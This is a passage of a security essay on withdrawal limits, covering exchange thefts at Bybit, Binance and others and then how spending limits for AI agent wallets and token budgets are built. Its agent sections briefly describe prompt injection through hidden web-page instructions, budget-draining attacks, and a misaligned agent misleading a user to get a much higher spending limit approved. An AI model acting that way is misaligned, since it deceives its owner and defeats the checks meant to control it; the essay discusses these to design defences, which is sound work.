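Attackers may also trip a breaker deliberately to shut a service down. The ERC-7265 design allows for recent deposits, so depositing money and soon withdrawing it doesn't cause a stop. After a while, the deposit becomes part of the protected total. An attacker could deposit $50 million in a service holding $100 million, wait until then and withdraw it. That would remove a third of the service's money at once, enough to trip a 25% breaker. If the breaker blocks or delays the withdrawal, the attacker still gets the $50 million back and pays only transaction fees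 and the cost of tying up the money.

Lengthening the period in which deposits count as recent makes this attack slower and more expensive, but leaves new deposits unprotected for longer. Bank conceded that a false alarm could amount to a denial-of-service attack, and said developers could reduce the risk by adjusting the settings. The essay replies that nobody yet knows how to choose those settings well, and that a service's needs change as it grows.

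Stopping less of the service would reduce the harm from both accidental and deliberate alarms. The breaker could hold large withdrawals for review while small ones continued under a token bucket. The attacker with $50 million would then mostly delay their own withdrawal, and other customers could still take out small amounts. The attacker could block those customers only by splitting the money into enough small withdrawals to use up the shared allowance. A separate allowance for each customer would prevent that, but it would let a thief who controlled many accounts take more.

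## 2024 to 2026: thefts through authorised signing, from Bybit to Binance

A valid signature proves that someone used the right key, but not that the signers knew what they were approving or that the request came from someone entitled to make it. In the largest thefts since 2024, thieves apparently got the exchanges' own staff or software to sign.

### DMM Bitcoin and WazirX, 2024

On 31 May 2024 thieves took 4,502.9 bitcoins, then worth about $308 million, from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. According to the FBI, a North Korean hacker posing as a recruiter had sent a job test containing malicious code to an employee of Ginco, which supplied the exchange's wallet software. The hackers later impersonated this employee to get into Ginco's internal communications, and the FBI believes they used that access to alter a genuine payment request from a DMM employee. DMM Bitcoin covered the loss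 with money from its parent group, then closed and transferred its customers to another exchange.

Seven weeks later, the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million, roughly 45% of its holdings. Its multi-signature wallet needed approval from three WazirX signers and from Liminal, a custody company. The wallet also had a whitelist of addresses it could pay. WazirX said its staff had signed a different transaction from the one Liminal's interface displayed. Liminal denied that anyone had breached its systems and pointed to WazirX's computers. Customers had to wait more than a year to withdraw.

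The whitelist did not help WazirX because the fraudulent transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet, along with its signature rules, instead of making a payment. The thieves could then send the funds anywhere.

### Bybit, 21 February 2025

Bybit, a large exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion in the same way. It kept much of its ether in a cold wallet built with software from the company Safe. The wallet was a smart contract that carried out a transaction once enough of Bybit's signers had approved it. The signers prepared each transaction on Safe's website and signed it on separate hardware devices.

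Early in February, hackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe and used his access to the company's cloud storage. On 19 February they altered the website's code so that it changed transactions only when Bybit's wallet was involved. The site worked normally for other customers.

Two days later Bybit started a routine refill from the cold wallet. The website showed the signers the transfer they expected but sent a different transaction to their signing devices, which displayed it as code that was hard to interpret. Three people approved it, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou. About two minutes after the theft, the hackers restored the website's original code.

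The transaction the signers approved made the wallet run code the hackers had prepared. This moved no ether, but it changed the address from which the wallet loaded its own program. From then on the wallet ran the hackers' program, which let them withdraw everything without Bybit's signatures. They took about 401,000 ether and more than 110,000 tokens whose value follows ether's.

The theft happened while the exchange was using its cold key for a refill, the step that Jain and colleagues had modelled as the main danger to cold storage. The contract checked only that enough people had signed, so nothing limited what one approval could do.

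An ordinary limit on payments might not have helped. The transaction's amount was zero, so a rule such as "no more than 50,000 ether a day" would have let it through, and the hackers' new program could then have removed the rule. The limit needed to cover changes to the wallet itself. A vault-style delay before every such change would have given Bybit a chance to cancel it, if somebody was watching.

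Dividing the ether among ten wallets would have been simpler, and one mistaken approval would have exposed only about $150 million. Dividing the coins had not helped Bitfinex, where software approved thousands of transfers in a row, but at Bybit people would have had to approve each wallet's transfer separately. The same trick might have worked on all ten wallets, but the hackers would have had to wait for ten refills, and Bybit discovered the theft soon after the first.

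Bybit lost around 7% of the roughly $20 billion it held for its customers, but by Zhou's account the thieves took most of the customers' ether. Customers withdrew billions of dollars in the following days, and Bybit kept paying them. Within three days it had replaced the ether through loans, purchases and large deposits. Two months later, Zhou reported that investigators had frozen less than 4% of the stolen funds.

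### The route into Binance

The Binance theft of 29 October 2026 was about four times as large as the Bybit theft. The attackers had reached the signing software, so, unlike at Bybit, they did not need to deceive anyone at the moment of signing. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they reached it, based on the incident report that Binance published on 3 November.

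In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team used a search engine to find a developer tool and downloaded a version that attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, gave him a new computer and reset his credentials. But the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

In September they contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, on a recruitment site by posing as a project director at a non-existent company. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against Binance's signing system.

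By its own count, Binance stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats during the year, but one successful attack cost it $6.3 billion.

Matthews (2026) reports in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* that the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs attributed the attack with high confidence to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. The FBI, which had blamed the same group for the Bybit theft, agreed. North Korea denied it.

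### Twenty minutes on 29 October

According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*, the attackers moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance wallets on ten blockchains. Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) quotes TRM as finding that most of this left in about 20 minutes. If all of it had left in that time, the average would have been over $5 million a second.

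A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *币安63亿美元被盗细节披露* (2026), says the Binance theft began at 04:05 on 30 October, China time (20:05 UTC on 29 October). The attackers first took 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five hot wallets within four minutes. At the next day's price, the XRP was worth about $290 million, less than 5% of what they eventually took.

Within hours, the security company Blockaid published the best timeline of the thefts on Ethereum and related networks. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026) is a Chinese translation. Much of the timeline concerns "Binance 14", the public label for one of the exchange's main Ethereum hot wallets.

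| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The attack on the hot wallets begins, apparently with XRP |
| 20:20:59 | The attackers attach their own program to Binance 14 |
| 20:24:23 | One transaction takes about $2.5 billion from Binance 14 |
| 20:24 to 20:36 | Ten more hot wallets on four blockchains send funds to the same address |
| 20:41 | The attackers use Binance 14 to take 780 million USDC from another account, and soon afterwards 43 million more |
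| 21:44 | A second sweep takes over $200 million in new deposits from Binance 14 |

Binance noticed the theft at about the time the attackers were preparing the largest transaction. FintecDaily's *币安63亿美元黑客攻击事件始末* (2026), a translation of a New York Times reconstruction, puts the first signs of alarm at about 4:20 on Thursday afternoon, presumably New York time (20:20 UTC). Around 100 people joined an internal crisis group, which was probably too many to agree on a response in the four minutes before $2.5 billion left.

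An automatic stop could have acted sooner. Five XRP wallets had apparently been empty for more than ten minutes when the attackers attached their program to Binance 14. If the emptying of those wallets had suspended signing for every currency, it would have prevented at least the Ethereum losses. Suspending only XRP signing would not have helped, because those wallets were already empty.

### How a wallet came to obey someone else's program

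An ordinary Ethereum account has a key but no program. Since 2025, a feature called EIP-7702 has let the key's holder sign an authorisation that attaches a smart contract's code to the account. It is meant for conveniences such as combining several payments into one transaction. But a thief who controls the attached contract can empty the account.

Each authorisation includes a number that must match the account's running count of transactions. Payments to customers kept raising Binance 14's count, so the attackers could not be sure what it would be when their authorisation arrived. They therefore submitted 50 authorisations with consecutive numbers, of which one matched and the other 49 failed.

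Blockaid found that the attackers had practised the procedure on three wallets of their own, moving between $2 and $6 each time. They put the contract for the real theft on the blockchain at 15:59, more than four hours before they used it.

The first sweep came 3 minutes and 24 seconds after the authorisation took effect. The change was publicly visible on the blockchain, and Blockaid argues that this gave Binance time to respond, though only an automated response would have been fast enough. A program that still had access to the key could have noticed that a hot wallet had acquired unknown code and immediately signed a replacement authorisation.

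Tomlin (2026), in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, reports that the attackers needed only regular transfers to empty the other wallets. Each transfer carried a valid signature and, apart from its size and destination, looked like the thousands of withdrawals these wallets send every day.

### A stolen key or a hijacked signing system?

Blockaid assumed that the attackers had copied the wallets' private keys, but Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, states that the company had found no evidence of a key leak. According to Binance, the attackers submitted unauthorised withdrawals through a "service container", a self-contained piece of server software. Joshua Chu, a Hong Kong lawyer quoted in The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026), compared this to hijacking the system that tells a vault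 to release money.

Blockchain records cannot show whether the thief copied Binance's keys or got its signing system to sign, because the signatures look the same either way. Someone with either kind of access could have obtained 50 authorisations in advance. Binance's version is supported by its ability to examine its own servers, and TRM Labs also concluded that the evidence pointed to the signing infrastructure. However, Binance is not a neutral source, and CBINEWS's *币安遭窃取63亿美元加密资产，创史上最大规模数字资产盗窃案* (2026) reports that the attackers' malware destroyed some of the evidence by deleting its own tools and activity logs.

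If the attackers had to request every signature from Binance's signing system, that system could have rejected requests above a limit. But they could have bypassed any limit in Binance's software by signing on their own computers if they had copied complete keys.

Blockaid recommends its own product, Cosigner, which checks each transaction before an organisation signs it, and argues that with such checks a stolen key could not by itself move a nine-figure sum to an unknown address. This holds if no single computer has the whole key and the checking service controls a part that the thief lacks. But a thief who steals the complete key to an ordinary Ethereum account can skip the checks, because the network accepts any signature the key produces.

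### The wallet's balance was not the limit

Binance 14 held about $2.5 billion when the attackers first emptied it, but their control of the wallet cost Binance at least $3.5 billion, about 40% more. The balance just before the theft therefore understated how much a thief could take by controlling the wallet.

Most of the difference came from an account at Circle, the company that issues USDC. The Binance 14 wallet owned this account, which was a smart contract, so whoever controlled the wallet could give the account instructions. The attackers used this access to take 823 million USDC. A balance cap on Binance 14 would not have covered this money unless it also counted the accounts that the wallet controlled.

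The rest came from customers. Their deposits kept arriving after the first sweep, as at Bitstamp in 2015, and 80 minutes later the attackers collected more than $200 million of them. The Circle account means that the earlier formula for the most a thief can take, the opening balance plus deposits plus refills, needs another term for anything else the wallet controls:

*B* + *D* + *R* + *A*.

For Binance 14, *B* was about $2.5 billion, *D* was at least $0.2 billion by 21:44, and *A* was about $0.8 billion. It is not publicly known whether any refills arrived during the theft.

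The attached program also made new deposits easier to steal. A thief with an ordinary stolen key has to sign a new transfer for each theft and may be racing the owner to move the coins, as at Bitstamp. The attackers' program gave them control of Binance 14 until someone replaced or removed the program. The second sweep needed no further signature from the wallet, so locking the attackers out of the signing system would not have prevented it.

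Binance also could not prevent it by suspending its customers' deposits and withdrawals. The attackers' instructions went straight to the blockchain, bypassing the exchange's withdrawal system. An exchange that suspends deposits can stop crediting them to customers' accounts, but it cannot stop people from sending coins to an address they already have. The attackers' program was still attached at 22:00, more than an hour and a half after it took effect. Binance had revoked the authorisation by the time it issued its statement.

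### Where a limit is enforced

A withdrawal from an exchange passes through several systems. An application receives the customer's request, checks the balance and decides whether someone should review the withdrawal. It then asks the signing system for a signature, and the blockchain carries out the signed transaction. An exchange can set a limit at any of these stages, but the limit won't stop a thief who enters at a later one.

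| Where the limit is | Thief controls the requesting application | Thief sends requests straight to the signing system | Thief has copied the complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting application | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Signing system | Can hold | Can hold | Fails |
| Smart contract on the blockchain | Can hold | Can hold | Can hold |

CBINEWS reports that Binance's attackers bypassed the exchange's approval process for outgoing funds. One would expect this if approvals took place in the applications that send requests, and the signing system accepted any request with the right credentials. In that case, the approval rules could have worked on every ordinary withdrawal without ever being applied to the theft.

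If the signing system had instead kept its own running total and enforced a token bucket, with $500 million available at once and another $100 million each hour, the attackers could have obtained signatures for at most about $533 million in 20 minutes. By 21:44, if nobody had intervened, the maximum would have been $665 million. These limits are invented, and Binance might need higher ones on a busy day, but even with limits three times as high, the attackers would have got less than a third of what they took.

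That calculation depends on the signing system measuring everything it signs. Neither the authorisation that gave the attackers Binance 14 nor the transaction that Bybit's signers approved was a payment, so a limit that added up the amounts in each request would have recorded zero for both. The safest rule for a hot wallet is to sign only plain payments, whose amounts the signing system can read. Some legitimate operations need other kinds of transaction, which the exchange could send through a slower procedure with human review.

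The "can hold" entries in the table also assume that the thief cannot change the limit. The Bitfinex thief apparently raised a limit in less than a minute. The Binance attackers controlled two wallet developers' systems for nine days, and developers who maintain a signing system may well be able to change its settings. To hold against such an attack, a limit would need administrators other than the developers, with their own credentials and computers, and preferably a delay before any increase.

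A smart contract can enforce a limit even after a thief copies a key, but someone may have the power to replace the contract. Bybit's wallet was a smart contract, and one set of signatures was enough to replace its program. This approach also works only on blockchains that support smart contracts, and Binance needed hot wallets on at least ten blockchains.

Independence also makes a signing system less convenient. A system that relies on the application for information, such as whether a customer requested a withdrawal, can sign transactions based on false information. To check independently, it needs its own copy of the relevant records, which will sometimes differ from the application's copy for harmless reasons. A cap on total outflow avoids most of this problem because the system only has to add up the amounts it has signed.

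### Freezing the stolen coins

Binance regained some control over the loss only because nearly half the stolen assets happened to be stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, reports that Tether and Circle froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm.

Binance's first statement put the total frozen at about $3 billion, while TRM Labs counted about $2.7 billion. According to 东方财富网's *币安：截至10月31日已补足98%受影响代币资产* (2026), the incident report's figure was $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted by 3 November, out of $6.34 billion (45%). Freezing prevents the attackers from spending the money but does not by itself return it to Binance.

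TRM Labs estimated that bitcoin and ether worth about $2.4 billion could not be frozen, because no company issues them. The attackers also borrowed ether, using as collateral some of the stolen tokens that an issuer might freeze. If the issuer then froze the collateral, the lender would bear the loss and the attackers would keep the ether.

The contrast with Bybit comes largely from this difference in assets. Bybit lost ether and related tokens, and after two months investigators had frozen under 4%. At Binance, issuers froze over a third in the first hour. An exchange could therefore set lower balance caps on its online systems for assets that nobody can freeze. However, it would be relying on other companies to respond at any hour, and attackers could adapt by converting the freezable coins faster.

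The Straits Times reports that another blockchain-analysis company, Chainalysis, saw the attackers mixing the proceeds with funds from a September theft from Bitget, a smaller exchange. Bitget paused withdrawals after losing 449 million, apparently in US dollars, or about a fourteenth of what Binance lost. The mixing suggests that the same people laundered both sums, and perhaps stole them too. Bitget's smaller loss doesn't show that it had stricter limits, because an exchange can lose less simply by holding less, and the smaller sum may be a larger share of its customers' money.

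### Who paid, and how customers reacted

Binance promised to bear the whole loss. Its emergency fund, SAFU, held about $1 billion in bitcoin, only 16% of the loss. 财联社's *63亿美元！创纪录加密货币盗窃案，最新进展* (2026) reports that the exchange also drew on its treasury and part of an insurance fund for its futures business.

Binance owed customers particular coins, so it could not cover the loss with money alone. On 31 October it had matching coins worth about $5 billion, some 80% of the loss, and was buying the rest. Later that day it reported 90%, with the main currencies fully replaced. The incident report gave 98% for the same date. Few people trade the tokens that were still missing, so a large buyer needs time to find sellers. Japan's rule that exchanges must match online customer funds coin for coin would have required Binance to hold the replacements in advance.

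Customers also withdrew a net $4.72 billion as the exchange restored its services, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). Including the theft, Binance had to find about $11 billion within days. Its promise to cover all losses was worth something only because it could find that much money, which few exchanges could have done.

Continuing to pay withdrawals would also have put more money at risk. The attackers had emptied many of the hot wallets, so Binance would have had to refill them, perhaps from cold storage. It would have done so days after intruders had controlled its wallet developers' systems, and before an outside firm had checked that the intruders were gone. Bybit faced the same problem in 2025. Suspending withdrawals was therefore useful even after most of the money had left, because it gave staff time to rebuild the signing system before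 trusting it with more.

### Did Binance's cold storage work?

There is a good case that keeping coins offline limited Binance's loss. The exchange reported holding about $163 billion for its customers at the end of 2025. Even if falling prices had reduced this to $130 billion by October, the theft took about 5%. The attackers had spent five months on the operation and controlled the computers of people who built the wallets, yet every reported loss was from hot wallets. An exchange that kept all its coins online, as many did in 2011, could have lost everything in the same 20 minutes.

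Although the theft took only a small percentage of the exchange's holdings, it was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. It was more than twice the $2.9 billion that TRM Labs counted across nearly 150 incidents in 2025, and six times the size of Binance's emergency fund. Japan's 95% quota would not have prevented it, since an exchange with $130 billion could keep $6.5 billion online and still comply. Hong Kong's 98% quota would have allowed $2.6 billion online.

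Both descriptions are accurate. Cold storage kept the loss small enough for Binance to survive, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone had chosen $6.3 billion as an acceptable amount to lose. If the exchange had sized its hot wallets to its emergency fund, it would have kept about $1 billion online. That might have been impractical for a company whose customers can withdraw billions in a few days, though a signing system can release a large buffer gradually.

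Binance's limits are hard to judge because public accounts of its findings do not establish whether the signing system had any limits of its own, who could change them, or how much the hot wallets held on a normal day. The accounts also do not explain what the internal AI tool could do or why it could help an intruder reach other people's systems. Binance has hired an independent security company to review the incident and check its conclusions, but even a thorough review may leave gaps because the malware deleted its logs.

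### What a cold-storage ratio can show

Exchanges often publish the share of their assets that they keep offline, and customers reasonably treat a higher figure as better. If the figure is correct and nobody can reach the cold wallets through the online systems, the remainder is the share a thief could take by emptying every hot wallet at that moment. Binance's experience is consistent with such ratios being useful, since the thieves took the small part of its assets that they could reach and, as far as anyone has reported, none of the rest.

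The ether Bybit lost was in a cold wallet, so a cold-storage ratio published on the morning of the theft would have counted it as protected. Keeping the keys offline made no difference once the signers had approved the wrong transaction.

Two exchanges could each hold $10 billion and publish the same ratio, with 95% kept offline. One might keep all $9.5 billion of its cold reserves in a single wallet that three people can empty with one approval, so a mistaken approval could cost it the full amount. The other might divide its reserves equally among 20 wallets and require a separate approval for each, which would limit the loss from one mistaken approval to $475 million.

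Published ratios also have the same weaknesses as legal quotas. They can hide a heavy loss in one currency, as happened with ether at Bybit, and they leave out deposits and refills that arrive during a theft.

Outsiders can check some of this on the blockchain by adding up the balances of known addresses and seeing how often each one sends payments. A wallet that sends thousands of payments a day almost certainly has its keys online. A wallet that rarely sends anything may have its keys offline, but Bybit's cold wallet would have looked the same, and so would a wallet whose owner had lost the keys.

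Binance said it would publish an updated proof of reserves, which shows that an exchange holds enough coins to match what it owes. This can reassure customers that the replacement coins exist, but it cannot show how many of them an intruder could move, because a coin counts the same whether its key is in a vault or on a server. To judge that, customers would need to know the most that one approval can release, the most that the signing system will send in an hour, and who can raise those limits.

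## 2025 and 2026: how spending limits for AI agents are built

Companies that offer wallets for AI agents publish some details that Binance's customers could not find out, including the kinds of limit they enforce and who can raise them. Payments are usually small. For example, an agent buying data may pay a few cents at a time. Many of these wallets support x402, a protocol for payments between programs. Developers also limit what agents spend on computing, since every call to a language model costs money.

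### One payment, step by step

Suppose a user gives a research agent a wallet with limits of $5 per payment and $20 per day. The agent has spent $12 today, has $50 left, and tries to buy a market report for $4.

The model writes a payment request with the amount and the recipient. A policy check compares the request with the limits. The $4 payment is below the $5 limit, and it would raise today's spending from $12 to $16, which is below the $20 limit. The signing system then signs the payment, and the record of today's spending is updated to $16. The payments company Ripple documents a similar sequence for its wallets, with an optional human approval between the policy check and the signature.

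How much an attacker can take depends on which component the attacker controls.

| Component under the attacker's control | What the attacker can take, without refills |
|---|---|
| The model | $8 today, and all $50 by the fourth day |
| The policy check | All $50 at once, if the signing system relies on the check |
| The signing system | All $50 at once, even if the policy check works |
| The spending record | All $50 today, in ten payments of $5 |

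A web page with hidden instructions may be enough to take control of the model, so the other three components have to be out of the model's reach.

### Limits checked before signing

Circle, which issues USDC, also offers a wallet for AI agents. Circle splits the wallet's key into two parts. Every signature requires both, and the agent sees neither. The user can limit single payments and daily, weekly and monthly totals. If the user sets no limit, the default is 100 USDC a month. Circle measures the totals over a rolling window, so an agent can't spend a full daily limit just before midnight and another just after, as it could with a calendar-day limit.

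These limits count only USDC and EURC, a euro stablecoin, although the wallet can also hold ether and other tokens. On Ethereum, a token owner can also grant an allowance, which lets another address collect up to a set amount later without another signature from the owner. Circle therefore counts the full amount against the limit as soon as the agent submits the approval. But a new limit doesn't cancel old allowances. If an agent approved 1,000 USDC for a trading service in March, and the user set a limit of $20 a day in April, the service could still collect the 1,000 USDC in May.

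Changing a limit requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the user. An agent could get the code by reading the user's email, if it has access, or by misleading the user about what the code is for. Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions for AI agents, has the agent confirm the new limit with the user, run the command that changes it, and then enter the code. A misaligned agent could confirm a limit of $50 with the user and then request one of $5,000. skills.sh's *agent-wallet-policy*, a copy of another Circle instruction file, has the user run the command in their own terminal, which is safer if the agent can't control that terminal too.

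Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, keeps the keys to its agent wallets in an enclave, a protected part of its servers. Its *Policy Engine* compares each signing request with an ordered list of rules, applies the first rule that matches, and rejects the request if none does. Because only the first match applies, an earlier rule can override a spending limit. For example, if the first rule accepts any payment to a known supplier and the second rejects payments above 1 ether, a payment of 100 ether to that supplier goes through.

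An owner can also allow the wallet to sign hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a transaction that does not reveal the amount or the recipient. The policy engine therefore offers no conditions on hash signing for end users' wallets, so an owner who allows it allows payments of any size. Bybit's signers made a similar mistake when they approved a transaction they could not interpret.

Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* says the enclave will enforce the rules even if someone steals the owner's credentials. This can't be true of every credential, because an API key with permission to modify policies would let a thief change the rules first. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes additional limits per transaction and per session. A session limit caps the agent's total spending only if the agent can't start new sessions by itself.

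The custody company Fireblocks warns customers that its payment agent "enforces no spending limit of its own". The limits are in Fireblocks' policy rules, which can set a maximum per payment and per hour or day, restrict the recipients, and require a person to approve large payments. Fireblocks also recommends keeping little money in the agent's wallet, and calls the balance "a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend". But it also recommends regular refills, which remove that ceiling, and advises combining them with a rate limit.

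Some products automate the refills. *Agent Configuration*, the help page for another agent wallet, describes automatic top-ups from the owner's main account, up to a daily limit, and automatic returns of unused money to that account. An exchange makes the same two kinds of transfer between its hot and cold wallets.

Fireblocks suggests requiring two people to approve any change to the rules. This would stop one dishonest employee, but the Bitfinex thief reportedly had security tokens linked to two different email addresses. The two approvers therefore need separate devices and accounts that a single break-in won't expose.

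Under Human.tech's *Policy Controls*, a payment that would take the agent above its daily limit goes to the owner for approval instead of being refused. The limit therefore caps only what the agent can spend without approval, and the agent can exceed it by persuading the owner.

### Limits in a smart contract

A smart contract can enforce a limit without relying on any company's signing system. With Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, the owner approves a permission that names a spender, a token, an amount and a period, such as 10 USDC every seven days. The agent has its own key, and the contract lets the agent take money from the owner's account until it has used up that period's allowance. A thief who copies the agent's key can take up to 10 USDC a week until the permission expires or the owner revokes it.

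Each permission's allowance resets at regular intervals, according to the documentation for Base, the blockchain that Coinbase launched, so a thief can still take two allowances within minutes, one just before a reset and one just after. Each permission has its own allowance, and there is no field for a total limit shared by several agents.

A session key is a temporary key that works only under certain conditions. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain-services company, describes session keys for the MetaMask wallet with a time limit, a spending cap and a list of approved addresses. They use EIP-7702, the Ethereum feature that the Binance attackers used to attach their own program to a hot wallet. For session keys, the owner attaches a program that checks how the key is used. The program doesn't restrict the account's original key, so the agent must never have access to the original key.

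| Design | What checks the limit | What it can limit | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle agent wallet | Circle's systems | USDC and EURC per payment, day, week and month | Anyone with access to the wallet session and the emailed code |
| Coinbase policy | Coinbase's enclave | The amount and recipient of each request | Anyone whose API key can modify policies |
| Fireblocks policy | Fireblocks' systems | The amount per payment and per hour or day | Two approvers, if the owner follows the advice |
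| Coinbase spend permission | A smart contract | One token per period for one spender | The account's owner |

The smart contract protects best against a failure at the wallet company, but it covers only token spending on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Coinbase's enclave can check other kinds of transaction and also works on Solana. Even when an owner uses both, a spend permission does not limit what the account's own key can do.

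### Limits on payment cards

Fireblocks compares a fleet of agents to a set of corporate cards, each with its own limit and ledger. A company can also use actual cards by giving each agent a virtual card, which is a card number with its own limit. The card's issuer checks each purchase, so the limit does not depend on the agent behaving well.

Usually the agent has to enter the card number on a merchant's website, where a thief may copy it. The agent wallets from Circle, Coinbase and Fireblocks avoid this risk by never showing the agent the wallet's keys. However, a company can dispute a fraudulent card payment afterwards, which it can't do with most blockchain payments.

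Card issuers also reserve money before they pay. When a guest checks into a hotel, the issuer typically places a hold on part of the card's limit, days before the hotel sends the final bill. Without holds, a guest with a $1,000 limit could check into five hotels at $800 each, because none would have charged the card yet. The final charge can still exceed the amount the issuer first approved, for example when a diner adds a tip to a restaurant bill.

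### Sixty-three computing bills that ran over

AI companies charge for language models by the token, which here means a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step can therefore run up a large bill without buying anything. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues such cases from public reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs.

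Khan chose 21 popular projects, most of them tools for building agents, and searched their reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". He kept 110 of the 167 candidates. He classed 63 as confirmed incidents, 28 as gaps that the developers had acknowledged, 14 as requests for budget features and five as borderline. He also sorted all 110 by cause.

| Main cause | Reports |
|---|---|
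| The agent keeps retrying | 27 |
| The software reports costs badly or not at all | 22 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 |
| Storage multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The software has no working overall budget | 12 |
| Work passed to several sub-agents multiplies the cost | 11 |
| The software silently drops settings meant for the model's provider | 6 |
| Images or other media cost far more than expected | 6 |

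The causes assigned to the reports are only a rough guide. A second reader classified the reports independently and agreed closely with the first on whether each was a bug, a request or a developer's comment (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less on causes (a kappa of 0.44). The figure of 63 also depends on judgement, and Khan notes that no single column of his published data reproduces it.

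Khan selected projects partly because they had reported budget problems, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are. But it does show that separate teams, including teams at AI companies, keep making the same mistakes. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days.

Developers often fixed a bug within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which they had prevented the overrun before a user paid for it. We would expect this in a collection of bug reports, because people rarely report overruns that were prevented. The finding is still a good argument for a general spending cap, which limits the cost of bugs that nobody has found yet.

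### Reserving money before spending it

A program that checks spending only after each call to a model will allow the call that breaks the limit. Khan ran the same retry loop 30 times with each of six tools and a limit of two cents. Five tools went over every time. Three of those limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and two checked the cost after each call. Khan's own tool never went over, because it estimates the most a call could cost and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it.

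The estimate has to be high enough to be safe, so some of the budget may go unused. In one trial with a limit of $0.05, Khan's tool allowed 22 of 40 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total. It refused the other 18 because it was reserving roughly $0.0104 a call, 5.6 times the actual cost of about $0.0018, and only $0.0096 was left.

Reservations matter even more when several agents spend at once. In another experiment, three sub-agents tried to make one call each at the same time. Each call was estimated to cost 0.031 cents and actually cost 0.023 cents.

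| How the sub-agents used the budget | Budget | Calls allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checked the shared total, made its call, then recorded the cost | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Each had to reserve 31 units from the shared total before calling | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Each received a third of the budget at the start | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Each received a third of the budget at the start | 100 | 3 | 69 |

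When the three sub-agents did not reserve their estimated costs in advance, they overspent in all 30 runs, because all three checked the total before any had recorded a cost. Reservations prevent this if checking the total and deducting the estimate happen as one step, so that no other sub-agent can act in between.

Two calls would have cost 46 units, within the budget of 60. But the first reservation left only 29 units, and a second call needed to reserve 31. If another sub-agent had waited for the first call to finish, the unused part of the reservation would have gone back into the budget, leaving 37 units, enough for a second call. Equal shares worked worse at this size, because each sub-agent had only 20 units and none could make a call.

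Payments need reservations for the same reason. In Fireblocks' version of x402, the agent signs an authorisation and the merchant's payment processor collects the money later. The wallet's balance doesn't fall until then, so an agent could sign several authorisations against the same $5. The blockchain won't pay out more than the wallet holds, but a daily limit has to count each authorisation when it is signed. Otherwise the agent could sign for more than the limit before the payments are counted.

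Unexpected retries can also cause an agent to pay twice, according to *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a guide to Amazon's payment service for agents republished by HKU SPACE. If a request times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. The limit should keep counting the payment until its outcome is known. Otherwise, if the payment did go through, the agent could spend the same allowance twice.

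### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

If an agent with $100 gives $40 to one sub-agent and $30 to another, its own budget must drop to $30. If the sub-agent with $40 creates sub-agents of its own, their budgets must come out of that $40. As long as every transfer reduces the giver's budget by the same amount, the agents together can never spend more than $100, however many there are.

A program breaks the rule if it copies a budget instead of dividing it. Khan's tool uses the programming language Rust to prevent this. Each budget is a value that the program can't copy. Splitting a budget uses up the original and creates two new ones that add up to it. Code that copies a budget, or spends one the program has already given away, doesn't compile. The purses described earlier enforce the same rule, with a bank keeping the accounts.

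This protects against programmers' mistakes but doesn't make the spending limit itself stronger. In Khan's tests, a Python counter with a proper lock also prevented overspending by several sub-agents, and for a single agent four lines of Python were enough. Khan estimates that his budget type would directly fix the problem in at most about 12 of the reports, those about missing budgets. In the others, an ordinary spending cap would limit the cost without fixing the cause. None of the 21 projects is written in Rust.

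The tool also relies on the AI company to report usage correctly. It can miss the cost of cancelled calls and of hidden reasoning, which some companies bill beyond the output limit the user sets. It works within one running program, so agents on separate servers need a shared record.

### Budgets that a retry cannot renew

Some attackers try to waste an agent's computing budget instead of stealing its money. They may hide long passages of useless text in what the agent reads, which makes each later call use more computing power, or send false error messages so that the agent keeps retrying. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a defence that routes every call to a model or tool through a gateway the agent can't bypass.

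The gateway reserves the most a call could cost, sends the call, records the actual cost and returns the unused part of the reservation. It releases the result to the agent only after checking it. Its accounts always satisfy

*H* = *S* + *P* + *N* + *U* + *V*.

Here *H* is the total budget, *S* is what the agent has spent, and *P* is what the gateway has reserved for unfinished calls. *N* is the unspent money already given to subtasks, *U* is money not yet given to any subtask, and *V* is a recovery fund.

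For example, a job might start with 100,000 tokens, of which 20,000 are in the recovery fund. The gateway gives a subtask 30,000, reserves 10,000 of them for a call, and finds that the call used only 6,000. The accounts then read

100,000 = 6,000 + 0 + 24,000 + 50,000 + 20,000.

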